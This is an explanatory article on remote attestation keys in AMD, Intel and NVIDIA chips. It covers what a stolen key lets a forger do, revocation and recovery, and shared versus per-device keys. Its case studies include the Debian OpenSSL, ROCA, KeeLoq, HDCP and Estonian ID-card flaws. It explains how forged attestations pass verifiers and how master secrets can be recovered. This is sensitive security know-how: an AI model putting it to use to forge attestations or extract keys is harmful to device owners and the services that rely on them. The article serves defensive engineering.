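# Per-Device Keys, Revocation and Recovery After an Attestation Key Is Compromised

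## What an attestation key does and what its theft allows

Remote attestation lets one party, the verifier, check a computer from a distance. The device sends a signed statement about its identity, firmware and configuration, and the verifier checks the statement and decides whether to trust the device. Engineers call this statement an attestation, and Intel calls it a quote. The device signs it with a private key, the attestation key, which should never leave the chip. Intel's and AMD's server processors, NVIDIA's graphics processors for AI and Android phones all offer some form of remote attestation.

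A device usually has to pass attestation before it is given access to something valuable. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference model for attestation, gives the example of a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that has passed. On NVIDIA's Blackwell systems, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the graphics processor releases the session keys for its protected mode only after the attestation has been validated. Anyone who can produce an acceptable attestation can pass such a check, and a thief who has copied a device's attestation key can produce them at will, without having the device.

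### One attestation from start to finish

AMD's SEV-SNP, a feature of its server processors, is a good worked example. It runs a virtual machine in encrypted memory, out of reach of the cloud operator's software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the attestation exchange in detail.

It starts before anyone asks a question. While the virtual machine is loading, a small separate processor on the same die, the AMD Secure Processor, takes a hash of what goes into memory. A hash is a short fingerprint of fixed length (48 bytes here). Any change in the data changes it, and nobody can feasibly construct other data with the same one. The secure processor builds the fingerprint page by page:

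new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

Each step includes the previous step's result, so the final digest, called the measurement, depends on every measured byte, where it was loaded and the order of loading.

The verifier then sends a nonce, a random number that it uses once. The virtual machine places the nonce in a 64-byte field reserved for its own data and asks the secure processor for a report. A report that contains the right nonce must have been made after the verifier chose it, so an attacker cannot replay an old report. The report is about a kilobyte long and also contains the measurement, an identifier for the chip, the firmware versions and settings such as whether debugging is on.

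The chip then signs the report. A digital signature uses a matching pair of keys. The owner signs a message with the private key, and anyone who has the public key, which the owner can share freely, can check that the signature matches the message. AMD calls its private signing key the VCEK. The chip derives it, using a one-way function, from its firmware versions and from secrets that AMD wrote into the chip's fuses at manufacture. A fuse is an on-chip bit that can be changed only once. The firmware, together with the microcode and hardware it depends on, makes up the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must be sound for the attestation to be trustworthy. Vendors label the updatable parts with security version numbers (SVNs), which they raise when a release fixes a security flaw. An AMD report includes SVNs for the secure processor's bootloader and the microcode, among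 other parts.

The verifier now fetches certificates from AMD to find out whose key this is. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The issuer's key can have a certificate from a higher issuer, and the resulting chain ends at a root key that the verifier trusts without further proof. In AMD's chain, the root key certifies an intermediate key for a processor family, and the intermediate key certifies the individual chip's key for one set of firmware versions. The root certificate is signed only with the root key itself, so the verifier has to compare it with a copy it already holds; otherwise, someone in control of the network could substitute a whole chain of their own. The verifier also consults AMD's certificate revocation list, a signed list of certificates AMD has withdrawn, and then checks the signature on the report.

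The verifier checks the report's contents last. It compares the measurement with the value it expects, confirms that the nonce is its own and that debugging is off, and rejects firmware below a minimum version. Passing every check doesn't establish that the software is any good, or that nobody broke into it after launch.

Other vendors arrange the same parts differently. In NVIDIA's H100, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), the fuses hold a device identity key, and the graphics processor derives a separate attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate, completing a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier asks an NVIDIA server whether any of the certificates have been revoked, then compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes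 in signed files. In Intel's scheme, dedicated protected software on the server signs the quote. The verifier checks listed in Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* cover the same items as AMD's: the signature and certificate chain, the TCB level, the measurements, and the nonce or other data that the machine supplied.

### What changes when the key gets out

Asad and colleagues write that a valid signature proves that the report came from genuine AMD hardware. Taken alone, the mathematics cannot establish that much. The check has three inputs,

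verify(public key, report, signature) → valid or invalid

and none of them records where the signing took place. A laptop with the stolen key produces signatures of exactly the same standing as the chip's. The step from "this key signed" to "this chip signed" depends on the key existing nowhere but in the chip. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, a design for a general-purpose verifier, put an assumption of this sort in writing: nobody can manipulate the hardware into producing valid attestations that make false claims. Key theft breaks it.

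The remaining checks don't catch the thief either. The nonce prevents the reuse of old reports, but the thief can sign a new nonce with the stolen key. In most deployments the expected measurement isn't secret, since anyone with the same software can compute it with public tools. The thief can therefore put the right value in the report, along with an up-to-date firmware version.

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a protected virtual machine. In a common arrangement, the machine puts a hash of its connection key in the attestation report's 64-byte field, and the hospital concludes that its encrypted connection ends inside protected memory. A thief with an ordinary server puts in the hash of their own connection key and signs the report with the stolen attestation key. The hospital then opens a properly encrypted connection to the thief, who never had to break the memory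 encryption of a real AMD chip.

Android phones without attestation hardware produce the same sort of certificate in software and sign it with a key that has been public from the start, in Android's published source code. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* warns developers that such an attestation might come from an attacker pretending to have secure hardware. A leaked attestation key provides about as little assurance as this public key, but verifiers do not yet know that it has leaked.

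Researchers have used a forged attestation against a live service. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes the WireTap work, which researchers disclosed on September 30, 2025. They obtained a signing key from an Intel platform and used it to forge quotes that Intel's own verification library accepted. With one forged attestation, they joined the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain, and received its consensus seed, a secret meant only for attested machines. No users lost anything because it was a test network, but the mechanism that admitted them was the real one.

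Nothing in a forged attestation shows that the key was stolen, either. TEE.fail, a later paper on key extraction, built a bot that signed fake quotes with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists and told verifiers to refresh their stored copies, because a verifier with an old list would keep accepting the fake quotes. On AMD chips, the VCEK certificate contains the chip's identifier, which a forger cannot change. Every forgery therefore carries the identifier of the chip whose key was stolen, so defenders can look for that identifier and revoke the certificate.

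The likelihood of theft depends a good deal on who has the chip. AMD trusts the company that physically hosts the server not to attack the chip, and leaves invasive physical attacks outside its threat model. That is reasonable when the host is a large cloud provider, but less so for other uses. Birkholz and colleagues note that in many cases the device's owner is the person who must not be able to extract the key, and they mention phone users as an example.

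### Four keys that are easy to confuse

News of a "stolen key" can refer to several quite different secrets, and the remedy for one may be useless for another.

| Key | Who holds it | Who checks its signatures | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | The chip (in some designs, every chip of a batch) | Outside verifiers | Sign false statements under that chip's or batch's identity |
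| Certificate-issuing key | The vendor | Outside verifiers | Certify freshly made keys as belonging to genuine chips, in any number |
| Firmware-signing key | The vendor | The chip, as it starts | Get altered firmware past the chip's signature check |
| Licence-signing key | The authority that governs the chips | The chip, as it runs | Issue the signed permissions that such chips need in order to keep running |

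For attestation, the issuing key is the worst of these to lose. Revoking forged certificates one at a time does not solve the problem, because the thief can make more. The vendor has to revoke the issuing key's certificate, which also invalidates the certificates of all the genuine chips beneath it. If the stolen key is the root, there is no higher key with which to revoke it. AMD therefore keeps its root key in hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices for storing keys) and, as Asad and colleagues describe, uses it only to sign the intermediate keys. Intel also has to protect a database of platform root keys. Its registration service for multi-processor servers authenticates each server as genuine and not revoked, and Intel then stores the platform's root keys, from which it derives the public keys that it certifies.

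A stolen firmware-signing key is not enough to forge an attestation. The H100 checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware images before it runs them, and a thief with NVIDIA's key could pass that check. But the altered firmware would still have a different hash. In the layered designs that Birkholz and colleagues describe, each stage measures the next one before starting it. A verifier that compares these measurements with reference values should therefore detect the change, provided that the measuring stage is intact. This protection does little against a thief who owns the chip and wants only to remove a restriction from the firmware, not to satisfy a verifier.

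A repair must reach whoever does the checking, as listed in the third column of the table. Verifiers check attestation signatures and certificates, so after a theft the vendor has to reach the verifiers, who generally want to know. The chip itself checks firmware and licences against a public key it already contains, so the replacement key has to reach the chip, and an owner who doesn't want it can keep the chip offline.

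### Revocation and recovery

A vendor can limit the damage from a theft in advance by giving each device its own key, so that a stolen key compromises only one device. AMD limits it further by tying the key to the firmware version. The derivation is one-way, so a thief who has only the key for one version cannot compute the key for the next.

The signatures don't reveal the theft, so it has to be detected from other evidence. Google cites analysis of attestation data in the wild, keys found on social media and other public sites, and reports from security researchers. Once Google knows of a leak, it revokes the key's certificate by publishing the serial number on a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer trust. This typically takes several days from discovery.

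A revocation list has no effect until verifiers have read it. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that answers queries about device identity certificates in real time. Intel requires production systems to store its revocation lists locally, and a stored copy expires 30 days after download. A verifier that replaces its copy only when it expires could therefore accept a stolen key for almost a month after Intel has revoked it.

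Revoking an attestation key makes verifiers stop trusting its signatures but does not change the chip. Verifiers cannot tell the chip's signatures from the thief's, so they refuse both, and the honest owner is left with a working device that verifiers do not trust. Recovery restores trust by giving the device something the thief lacks, either a new key with a new certificate or corrected firmware that verifiers can recognise by its higher version number. TCB recovery, Intel's procedure for a processor line with a security flaw, can require each affected machine to register with Intel again before it can attest.

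Recovery requires both revoking the old certificate and issuing a new key. If a vendor issues a new key but leaves the old certificate valid, the thief can keep using the stolen key. If it revokes the certificate without providing a replacement, the owner loses attestation through no fault of their own. The order also matters. Under Google's policy, it usually delays revoking leaked keys when the affected devices can securely receive new ones, and it takes the number of devices into account. This spares owners an interruption, but during the delay a verifier following Google's list accepts the thief's attestations.

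Recovery through new firmware also requires the device to hold a secret that the thief did not get. Asad and colleagues report that two researchers, Shen and Qin, extracted the root seed from AMD's Milan server processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. Each chip derives its attestation keys from this seed, which was enough to forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. A patch has since fixed the vulnerability they used, but anyone who already holds a chip's seed can also derive the new attestation key it uses after the update.

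## Choosing between one shared key, group keys and per-device keys

The damage from a stolen key depends on how many devices hold it. A manufacturer can put the same secret in every device it makes (a global key), give each batch its own (a group key), or give each device a secret that exists nowhere else (a per-device key). With a global key, a thief who extracts the secret from one device compromises all of them, which security engineers call a class break.

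Shared keys have led to class breaks in smart lamps, factory controllers and remote door openers. None of these keys was an attestation key, but sharing a key has the same consequences whatever the key is for.

### What one key opened

Philips Hue lamps accept firmware updates by radio. In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues showed that all lamps of a model used one secret key to decrypt updates and check that they were authentic. They recovered the key with equipment costing a few hundred dollars, and could then write firmware that any lamp of that model would accept. The key was symmetric, meaning that the same secret both creates and checks an update's authentication code, so every lamp contained what a forger needed. If Philips had used digital signatures, the lamps would have held only a public key, which the researchers could not have used to forge updates.

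The team also found a flaw that let them take over lamps from a distance. An attacker with both could infect one lamp and use it to load new firmware onto its neighbours, which could do the same to theirs. Assuming a reach of 100 metres, the team estimated that about 15,000 lamps scattered at random over Paris would be enough for the infection to cross the city. The malicious firmware could block all later updates, leaving replacement of the lamp as the only practical repair. The researchers never built such a worm, but they tested the two parts separately on lamps they owned.

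Philips confirmed the findings and in October 2016 released an update meant to cut the takeover range to a metre or less. This slowed the spread but left the shared key in place. *Don’t be silly* (Itkin, 2020), a follow-up by the security company Check Point, reported that an attacker could still load malicious firmware onto a lamp. Ronen and colleagues had recommended either digital signatures or a separate key for each lamp, which the radio standard already supported. They thought that protecting such cheap hardware against key extraction would usually cost too much, and that keys leak in other ways anyway. In 2015, for example, a master key stored in every manufacturer's certified products under the same lighting standard had appeared online.

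Siemens' S7-1200 and S7-1500 controllers run production machines in factories around the world. The company's security advisory *Weak Key Protection Vulnerability in SIMATIC S7-1200 and S7-1500 CPU Families* (2022) disclosed that an attacker could learn a private key built into a whole product family by attacking a single controller. Siemens had chosen fixed keys in 2013 because, it said, there was no practical way to manage and distribute separate keys for industrial control systems.

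An attacker with the key and a copy of a controller's configuration could extract the passwords and cryptographic keys in it. An attacker on the network could read and alter traffic between a controller and its operators' screens. *The Race to Native Code Execution in PLCs*, by Claroty, the security firm that found the problem, makes the stronger claim that the key would give an attacker full control of every controller in the affected line and that the damage would be irreparable.

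Nobody can make the key secret again, but Siemens could repair most of the controllers by no longer relying on it. Newer versions protect the configuration with an individual password for each device, and the traffic with TLS 1.3, the protocol that also secures web connections. Customers must install the new firmware, and an engineer must also update the controller's project in Siemens's configuration software and download it to the device. Siemens planned no fix for one PC-based controller. It knew of no attacks, but considered misuse of the key increasingly likely.

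KeeLoq, a remote-control system for opening cars and garages, suffered a class break even though each remote had its own key. The manufacturer computes those keys from a single manufacturer key, and the receiver holds a copy to work out the key of any remote the owner adds later. In *On the Power of Power Analysis in the Real World*, Eisenbarth, Kasper and colleagues (2008) recovered both kinds of key from commercial products, taking the manufacturer key from a receiver. With that key, an attacker can calculate the keys of other remotes from the same manufacturer without opening them. A new manufacturer key would protect only remotes made afterwards, because those already sold keep keys derived from the old one until someone replaces or reprograms them.

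### A product line of one million devices

Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million devices that can attest. A thief extracts the attestation key from one of them, and the manufacturer revokes that key. One measure of the damage is how many uncompromised devices also lose attestation. The other is how many devices a thief must break into to pose as 1,000 distinct chips, which matters to anyone who counts machines, such as an inspector checking how many chips a company runs.

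| Who shares a key | Innocent devices stranded by one revocation | Extractions needed to pose as 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 devices | 999,999 | 1 |
| Batches of 100,000 | 99,999 | 1 |
| Nobody (per-device keys) | 0 | 1,000 |

If *b* devices share each key, revoking one key also cuts off *b* − 1 uncompromised devices, and posing as *m* chips takes *m*/*b* extractions, rounded up. Here, using ten batches instead of one shared key reduces the number of uncompromised devices cut off by a factor of ten, but a thief still needs only one extraction to pose as 1,000 chips. Spreading those false chips across all ten batches would take only ten extractions. If reports contain a serial number, the thief can enter any number from the batch and sign the report with the shared key. Some batch schemes omit the serial number for privacy, and then the verifier cannot count devices at all.

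Batch keys also do worse as thefts add up. If thieves extract keys from ten devices chosen at random, they will hit 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5, of the ten batches on average. Revoking those batches cuts off about 650,000 devices that were never attacked. With per-device keys, the manufacturer revokes ten certificates without affecting any other device.

These numbers affect whether a manufacturer revokes a compromised key. A manufacturer with a global key can protect verifiers only by cutting off all its customers, so it will be tempted to wait. It has much less reason to wait if each device has its own key.

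### Deriving keys or generating them on the chip

One way to give each device its own key is to compute all the keys from a single master secret:

K_i = KDF(master, ID_i)

Here ID_i is the serial number of device *i*, and KDF is a key derivation function, which turns a secret and some other data into a new key. The manufacturer can recompute any device's key, so it doesn't have to store a million of them. But serial numbers are rarely secret, so anyone who obtains the master key can compute every device's key, as happened with KeeLoq. A thief who gets one device's key compromises only that device.

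A poor choice of KDF makes matters worse by letting a thief work backwards from a device's key to the master. Eisenbarth and Kasper, in slides on their KeeLoq work, compare two derivations. One of them uses XOR, a bit-by-bit operation that reverses itself. In simplified form:

K_i = master XOR ID_i, and therefore master = K_i XOR ID_i

Anyone who extracts one such remote's key and knows its serial number can work out the manufacturer key. The other derivation uses the KeeLoq cipher, so a thief with a remote's key would still have to break the cipher to get the manufacturer key. Even a sound derivation fails if the master key is stored in equipment that anyone can buy, as it was in KeeLoq's receivers. A manufacturer that derives its keys therefore has to keep the master key out of the equipment it deploys.

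Alternatively, each chip can generate a random key pair and never release the private key. The manufacturer reads out the public key and signs a certificate for it. The factory has no master key to steal, and an attacker who copies its records gets only public keys. Stealing the manufacturer's certificate-signing key would still affect the whole product line, because the attacker could certify fake chips, but it would not reveal the private keys of real ones.

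Server processors fall between the two methods. AMD's chips derive their attestation keys, but each chip uses its own secrets rather than a common master key. The platform root keys in Intel's database may be unrelated to one another, but a thief who copied the whole database could do about as much damage as one who stole a master key.

### The case for batches

Per-device keys are clearly better on the measures in the table, but some standards call for manufacturers to share attestation keys, mainly to protect privacy. The FIDO Alliance is the industry body behind common standards for signing in to websites with a phone or a plug-in security key. If every security key had its own attestation certificate, websites could compare certificates and recognise the same person under different accounts. Attestation should therefore identify a model and not an individual device, according to the FIDO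 Alliance's *The Truth About Attestation*. *Security Keys*, from the developers of the Chromium browser, treats departures from this as defects and lists three products whose older models "contain individually unique certificates".

The usual batch size is 100,000 devices, but sources differ on whether it is mandatory. In a public discussion of WebAuthn, the web standard for such sign-ins, Yuriy Ackermann quoted a passage according to which one of FIDO's protocols requires at least 100,000 devices to share a certificate. *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, from the security-key maker Yubico, describes the same figure as a recommendation.

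The older text of the Android Open Source Project's *Keys and Credentials* required manufacturers to share attestation keys among enough devices that nobody could use a key to identify a device. It gave one key for every 100,000 units of a product as "one way" to comply, not as a requirement. The project appears to have dropped the figure in September 2024. The Android Open Source Project's *Android 15* (2024) revised the wording to require that manufacturers prevent the keys from serving as *permanent* device identifiers. This seems to allow a device to have its own key as long as the key changes from time to time.

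Batch keys also simplify manufacturing, because a factory can load one key and one certificate into every unit of a batch, and nobody has to issue 100,000 separate certificates. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) explains that Google supplied batch keys to the makers of phones with Android 8.0 or higher, who had to install one on each device at the factory. However, a key delivered to a factory exists outside the chip and can leak without anyone attacking a phone. Barnes and Willden list accidental disclosure and mishandling, as well as extraction, among the reasons for revoking a batch key.

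There are privacy reasons to set a minimum batch size and security reasons to set a maximum. Ackermann objected to sharing one key across an entire model because, if a manufacturer had sold ten million devices and the key in one was compromised, verifiers would have to distrust them all. Lindemann (2019) proposed an upper limit of perhaps some millions of devices, noting that a key in more devices is also a more attractive target. Lundberg replied to such concerns that a certification body like FIDO should set these limits, not the web standard. He also thought people were overstating the danger, since few websites insist on attestation and the rest would lose nothing if a key leaked.

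That reply is reasonable for website logins, but it doesn't apply to a service that releases medical records or a secret model based on an attestation. The privacy argument is also weaker for servers, because identifying a server does not by itself link a person's visits to different websites, and AMD's reports already identify the chip. Where privacy does matter, a manufacturer can protect it without accepting the damage that comes with shared batch keys. Group signatures, such as the ECDAA scheme that Lindemann favoured and Intel's EPID, give each device its own private key but hide which device made a signature.

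### What a per-device key does not limit

A per-device key limits how many chips a thief can impersonate, but not how often. A stolen key that signs one attestation a second will sign about 2.6 million in 30 days, all under one chip's identity. If verifiers check only whether a chip is genuine, and never share records of which chip they checked, the thief can deceive any number of them. Lundberg noted that the harm from a compromised attestation key depends on when the breach happened and when someone discovered it. Per-device keys do not by themselves shorten the time between breach and discovery, although a chip identity that appears in too many places at once can expose the theft.

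A thief who extracts one chip's key may be able to repeat the extraction on other chips of the same model, because they share a design and often its flaws. Suppose that developing the method costs $100,000 and applying it to each chip costs $100 (invented figures). Posing as 1,000 chips would then cost $100,100 with a global key, which requires one extraction, and $200,000 with per-device keys, which require 1,000. If each extraction instead cost $10,000 in laboratory work, the total with per-device keys would be about $10 million. Per-device keys therefore protect well against large-scale impersonation only while each further extraction remains expensive.

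How much per-device keys help depends on how the attacker reaches the chip. Someone who needs each chip in a laboratory can attack only the ones they can obtain, while a flaw that software can exploit over a network may expose every connected machine. The researchers who attacked the Siemens controllers used a network flaw found across the product line. Per-device keys would have forced an attacker to reach each controller in turn, but might not have stopped one who could reach them all.

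Once a repeatable method of extracting keys is known, the manufacturer can revoke the certificates of chips whose keys it knows were stolen, but it usually can't tell which other chips have been broken into. Revoking every chip with the flaw would make attestation fail for as many innocent owners as revoking a global key would, while leaving those chips alone means trusting keys that may already be stolen.

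## Generating device keys that do not all fail together

An attacker normally needs access to a chip to extract its key. But if there is a fault in how chips generate their keys, an attacker may be able to work out a device's private key from its public key alone. The same calculation can then recover the private keys of a million devices, even if every key is different.

### Debian's short list of keys

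In September 2006 the maintainers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, changed their copy of the encryption library OpenSSL to stop a warning from a memory-checking tool. The change severely weakened the library's random number generator. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that the generator still took in the length of each block of random data, but no longer the data itself. Almost the only input that still varied was the process ID, the number that Linux assigns to a running program, which had only 32,768 possible values. Two similar machines that ran the same key-generating command under the same process ID got the same key, however long the key was.

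The number of possible keys depends on what one counts. The Debian Wiki gives 32,767 random streams for each of three processor types, because one process ID never occurs in practice. Yilek and colleagues also allowed for three ways OpenSSL could treat a small file in the user's home directory, and calculated 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 keys for each key size.

There were few enough combinations to try them all, so the team modified a copy of OpenSSL to imitate each one and generated a list of all the keys for eight common sizes, about 2.4 million in total. Any server whose public key was on the list was vulnerable. Defenders could block the listed keys, but an attacker could produce the same list within days and keep the private keys as well. The list also missed weak keys made by running the command with unusual options.

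Debian announced the flaw in May 2008. Installing the corrected library did not replace existing keys, so administrators also had to generate new ones and usually obtain new certificates. Yilek and colleagues checked more than 50,000 web servers daily, starting four days after the announcement, and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the initially vulnerable servers still had weak keys. In 24 cases, some of the companies that issue website certificates had given a server a new certificate for the same weak key.

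*Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) reports that a 2013 survey still found the weak keys on 31,111 servers that accept remote logins, 0.34% of those with RSA keys. *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024) is a personal account by someone who noticed the fault nearly a year before its disclosure but did not report it. It says attackers were still exploiting the fault 16 years after the announcement.

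### ROCA: random numbers in a bad formula

The chipmaker Infineon had a working random number generator, but its library put the random numbers into a formula that let attackers work them out. Nemec, Sys and colleagues published the flaw, which became known as ROCA, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* in October 2017.

An RSA private key consists of two large secret primes, *p* and *q*. The public key contains their product, *N* = *pq*, and the system is secure only if nobody can find the primes from *N*. Large primes take a smartcard a long time to find, so Infineon's library looked only among numbers of this form:

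p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here mod means the remainder after division. *M* is the product of the first several primes (for a 2048-bit key, the 126 primes from 2 to 701) and is the same in every chip. Only *k* and *a* are random. In a 2048-bit key, each prime is 1,024 bits long and *M* takes up 971 of them, leaving about 53 bits for *k*. Together, *k* and *a* still allow roughly 2³⁰⁹ combinations, so no two chips would produce the same prime by chance, and nobody could list all the possibilities, as people could with Debian's keys.

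The formula nevertheless leaves a detectable pattern in every key. Dividing *p* by any prime factor of *M* eliminates the *k·M* term, so the remainder is that of a power of 65537. It can only be 1 or 10 when the divisor is 11, and 1, 10 or 26 when it is 37. The same restrictions apply to *N*, because the product of two powers of 65537 is also a power of 65537. An ordinary key can leave any of 10 remainders when divided by 11 and any of 36 when divided by 37, so only one in 60 passes both tests by chance. Nemec and colleagues used all 39 primes up to 167. Their test takes microseconds, and the chance that it wrongly flags an ordinary 512-bit key is about 2⁻¹⁵⁴.

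The formula also makes *N* easier to factor. A method due to Don Coppersmith can reconstruct a prime once about half of its bits are known, and a correct guess of *a* supplies the equivalent of 971 bits out of 1,024. For a 2048-bit key, *a* has about 2²⁵⁵ possible values, far too many to try. But the method needs far fewer than 971 bits, so the researchers replaced *M* with a smaller number that divides it. The primes still fit the formula, and the number of guesses falls to about 2³⁴, or some 21 billion.

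| Key length (bits) | Longest time on one processor core | Cost on rented Amazon servers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1024 | 97.1 days | $76 |
| 2048 | 140.8 years | $40,305 |
| 3072 | 2.84 × 10²⁵ years | $8.13 × 10²⁷ |
| 4096 | 1.28 × 10⁹ years | $3.66 × 10¹¹ |

These are worst cases, and the average is half as much. The work divides easily among machines, so 1,000 cores would break any 2048-bit key within about 51 days. The team factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys, but at 2048 bits it ran the full calculation only on keys it knew would need few guesses, so the figures for 2048 bits and above are extrapolations. A 4096-bit key is easier to break than a 3072-bit one because the library used a much larger *M* for it, which left more room for shrinking.

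Some of the affected chips were Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), security chips that can produce an attestation by signing a record of the software a computer has started. Nemec and colleagues found TPMs that generated weak keys in 10 of the 41 laptop models they sampled. An attacker who factored such a TPM's attestation key could forge its attestations without touching the laptop. The TPM's identity key, which the manufacturer installs and the owner cannot change, was also vulnerable.

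### How Estonia repaired its identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to thousands of services and to sign documents with legal force. Cards issued from October 2014 contained the flawed Infineon library and had 2048-bit keys. Nemec and colleagues reported the flaw to Infineon in February 2017. Austria voided certificates issued before June 9 because of the same flaw and then warned Estonia. But according to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) at first decided that the warning did not concern the Estonian card.

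The researchers themselves notified RIA on August 30. According to the official notice quoted in Schneier on Security's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card*, the flaw affected almost 750,000 cards. RIA restricted access to the public database of card keys because an attacker needs a card's public key to begin. It had two months to find a remedy before the researchers published their method on October 30.

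*ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) describes how revoking the certificates immediately would have disrupted health systems, tax services and the government's own exchange of documents. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* estimates that replacing the cards would have taken at least a year. But the chip also supported elliptic-curve signatures, which don't use the faulty prime generator. Estonia decided to have each card generate new elliptic-curve keys and to issue new certificates for them. It already had a system for updating cards over the internet, which it had used to replace incorrectly coded certificates, but the system could not handle so many cards at once.

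The change also required updates to drivers, websites and file-encryption software. ID.ee's *Updates for ID-card Security Risk in November 2017* warned service providers that renewed cards could no longer sign files in an older document format.

Renewals began on October 25. On November 3, the police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, which stopped services from accepting the old certificates but still let holders renew their cards from home. By November 6, about 92,000 people had renewed remotely and 28,000 at police service halls, according to RIA's *120 000 ID-cards have been updated*. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 330,000 more cards were renewed in the next month.

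By the end of March 2018, Estonia had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those used electronically. It then revoked the certificates of nearly 300,000 others, though those cards remained valid as physical identity documents (RIA, *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*, 2018). Together, these add up to the roughly 800,000 flawed cards in RIA's later review. The figure of 760,000 is lower, probably because some people had renewed before the suspension. RIA knew of no case of misuse.

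To keep its services running, Estonia took the risk of letting them accept the flawed certificates for 65 days after the warning. Few people knew the attack method for most of that time. An attack would have cost up to $40,000 per card, which would have made mass impersonation expensive but would not have protected a particularly valuable victim.

### HDCP: forty devices reveal the rest

HDCP, developed by Intel, is a copy-protection system for the connection between a video player and a screen. Every device has its own set of 40 secret numbers, but the issuing authority calculates all the sets from one master table, so any two devices can compute a shared key even if they have never connected before.

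A version with two secret numbers per device shows how it works. Suppose the master table is

S = [3 5; 5 2]

with the semicolon separating its rows. Each device has a public vector of zeros and ones, and its secrets are the table multiplied by that vector:

- Device A has the public vector (1, 0) and the secrets (3, 5).
- Device B has the public vector (1, 1) and the secrets (3 + 5, 5 + 2) = (8, 7).

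To agree on a key, each device uses the other's public vector to determine which of its own secrets to add. A adds 3 + 5 and gets 8. B uses only its first secret, which is also 8. The two results always match because the table is symmetric.

Suppose a thief extracts the secrets of both devices. A's secrets are the first column of the table. Subtracting them from B's gives (8 − 3, 7 − 5) = (5, 2), the second column. The thief now has the whole master table and can calculate the secrets of any device, including one the authority never issued.

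The real table has 40 rows and 40 columns, and each device's secrets give one linear equation per row. The secrets from about 40 devices with sufficiently different public vectors are therefore enough to solve for the table. Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues pointed this out in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (2001). In September 2010 someone posted a master key online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. The public never learned how that person obtained it.

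After about 40 thefts, the thief could invent new identities faster than anyone could revoke them. With a larger table, the thief would have needed more thefts, but the weakness would have remained.

### Copies outside the chip

A SIM manufacturer's records, like Intel's database of platform root keys, can expose many unrelated keys at once. A phone's SIM card shares a secret key with the mobile operator, so the card's manufacturer must give the operator a copy. In February 2015 *The Intercept* reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that British and American intelligence agencies had broken into the network of Gemalto, a large SIM manufacturer, and taken keys in bulk. Gemalto replied that an intrusion had probably happened but could not have led to a massive theft of keys.

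With public-key cryptography, the issuer does not need a copy of a device's private key, but a buyer cannot easily confirm that no copy was ever made. Estonia required its identity cards to generate their own private keys. Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, found that the manufacturer had nevertheless generated some keys outside the chip and had put the same private key on different people's cards, which allowed those people to impersonate one another. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reported that more than 70,000 cards had keys generated outside the chip. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing.

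A properly generated key can also leak while the chip is using it. In September 2024 the security company NinjaLab disclosed EUCLEAK, a flaw in Infineon's library for elliptic-curve signatures. An attacker with a device in hand and laboratory equipment could recover its private key, as NinjaLab demonstrated on a YubiKey 5 security key. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations. Its effect was narrower than ROCA's because an attacker needed physical access to each device, but owners of affected YubiKeys could not update the firmware.

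### Checks on a generator

A manufacturer that signs a certificate for every device sees every public key, so it can test them all with little computation. The simplest test is to look for duplicates. If 32,768 keys are equally likely, a sample of 214 has an even chance of containing a repeat, and a sample of 1,000 is almost certain to contain one. This test would have exposed Debian's fault within an afternoon. Comparing all the public keys would also have found the Estonian cards that shared a key.

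Two different RSA keys can also share a prime. For example, the toy keys 323 = 17 × 19 and 391 = 17 × 23 have a greatest common divisor of 17, which reveals the factors of both and so breaks them. A computer can find this divisor quickly even for very large numbers. Nemec and colleagues recount that an earlier team recovered 184 private keys this way from 3.2 million keys made for Taiwanese identity cards. A random sample of 1,000 would probably have contained none of the 184, so this test is worth running on every key.

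ROCA would have passed both tests. Researchers first noticed the flaw through an uneven spread of remainders. If ten sampled keys all leave a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, the chance of coincidence is about one in ten million. But an auditor has to think of that test, and Nemec and colleagues warn that a slightly different formula could hide the pattern without making the keys safe. An auditor therefore also needs to read the generator's design and source code. Infineon supplied its library only in compiled form, even for certification. Sampling keys would not have revealed HDCP's weakness, but anyone who worked through the published design could find it.

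Nemec and colleagues also suggest having two or more independent implementations generate each key together, so that a fault in one does not by itself weaken the key. This is slow for RSA on a smartcard. It is easier for elliptic-curve keys because the private key is a number. A device can add two independently generated numbers, and the sum is unpredictable as long as one of them is.

To rule out retained secrets, an inspector can check that the factory's records contain only public keys, and a chip can be designed to reject private keys from outside. But a chip that blocks imports has to rely on the generators it already contains, so it can't use one of the workarounds for ROCA, which was to import a key made by sound software.

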